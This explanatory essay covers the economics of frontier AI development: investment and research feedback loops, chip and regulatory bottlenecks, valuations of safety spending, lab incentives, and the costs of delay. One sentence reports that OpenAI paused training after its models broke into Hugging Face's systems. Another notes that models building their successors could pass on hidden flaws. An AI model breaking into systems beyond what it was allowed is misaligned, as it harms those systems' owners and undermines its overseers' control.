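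Labs also sometimes turn down money. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had also paused some training after its models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The delay probably cost OpenAI little, though, because customers could keep paying for older models until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Russell's argument is about whether labs would give up the goal itself, which would cost them far more.

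### What could slow the loops

Disappointing revenue would slow the investment loop first, because AI companies have promised to make large payments whether or not they find customers. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never comes. Google and Amazon would be hurt in several ways, since they are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers.

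Research could continue in existing data centres after a financial crash. By Greenblatt's formula, halving R&D compute while keeping the same research labour would slow software progress by only 27%. But if AI systems did all the research, they would need compute too, and halving the compute for both them and their experiments would halve the speed of progress. The second loop could therefore make AI development more dependent on investment, even as it reduces the need for human researchers.

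Physical shortages could have the same effect. According to Newsbeat's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, where a conflict or natural disaster could interrupt supply. It also warns that opposition to new data centres is growing. If Anthropic lost a large data centre, its others might not be able to make up for it. *When AI builds itself* also lists chip manufacturing and the electricity grid among possible limits, but describes a stall as unlikely. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times as it learned more and is not confident in this conclusion.

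Regulation could slow either loop, depending on its target. Rules about releasing models would reduce revenue but might have little effect on research inside the labs, since Anthropic uses unreleased models for its own work. Limits on R&D compute, which Tadepalli favours, would affect that research directly. Strict rules face strong opposition. Russell described a multibillion-dollar lobbying and publicity campaign by AI companies, and when Amodei called in September for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, President Trump rejected new rules.

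### The cost to everyone else

Market estimates include what customers would pay for AI, but not the risks it creates for everyone else. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on hard-to-detect flaws, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate properly.

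Jones estimates what it would be worth to reduce such risks. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person. This is more than a year's US GDP per head, which is about $95,000. If the risk is spread over two decades, it would justify spending $5,000 per person a year, or about 5% of GDP. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect spent 4% of GDP to reduce a 0.3% risk of death from Covid.

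Jones acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how well the spending would work. If spending $100,000 per person removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth $10,000. Even so, Jones thinks it is easy to justify spending at least $100 billion a year on AI safety in the United States, about a third of 1% of GDP.

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety during a sample week in July. Even if all its third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure had gone to research, 6% of that would be only about $2.4 billion at an annual rate. This figure excludes researchers' pay, and Anthropic calls its estimate of the safety share conservative.

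Labs have a weak financial incentive to spend more on safety because they bear little of the risk. Suppose a lab could get ahead of its rivals by skipping safety work, but this would add a one-in-10,000 chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, the added risk would cost Americans alone about $340 billion. For a lab like Anthropic, whose existing shares were worth $1.7 trillion in early December, the expected loss to shareholders would be $170 million. The risk to the lives of its roughly 5,300 employees would add about $5 million. A lab that counted only these losses would take the risk for a gain of $200 million, even though the cost to the country would be 1,700 times as large.

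Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But competition limits how far it can do this. Anthropic warns in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious rivals. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models under six months old, so it could lose many customers if it stopped releasing new ones.

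A lab that pauses alone also does little to reduce the risk, because its rivals continue. Anthropic therefore supports a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Jones suggests taxing AI chips and spending the money on safety, which would affect all the labs in a country at once.

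### The cost of delay

Slowing AI development also has downsides if AI would save lives and raise incomes. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown in AI would lead to preventable deaths. Just under 1% of Americans die each year. If human-level AI halved that rate as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would raise the average American's risk of dying that year by 0.45 percentage points. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.45 percentage points.

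Lost income raises that threshold. If AI also doubled everyone's income immediately, a year's delay would cost about $95,000 per person. With logarithmic utility, this is worth about $66,000 at today's value of a dollar, the same as avoiding a 0.66% risk of death. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 1.1 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate the loss from delay, because the benefits would take time to arrive. Medical trials take years, for example, and Jones expects weak links to slow the economic gains. Harms such as an engineered virus, however, could come quickly. If the benefits built up steadily over 20 years, the threshold would fall to about 0.7 points at a 5% discount rate.

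The answer also depends on whose interests count. About one in 20 Americans aged 80 dies within a year, so if AI halved their death rate, having it a year sooner would spare them a 2.5% risk of death. They could reasonably want AI to arrive sooner even if a year's delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Future generations have more reason to prefer caution, since they would lose everything if humanity died out but relatively little if AI arrived a year later. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and that would depend largely on whether researchers used the time to make AI safer.
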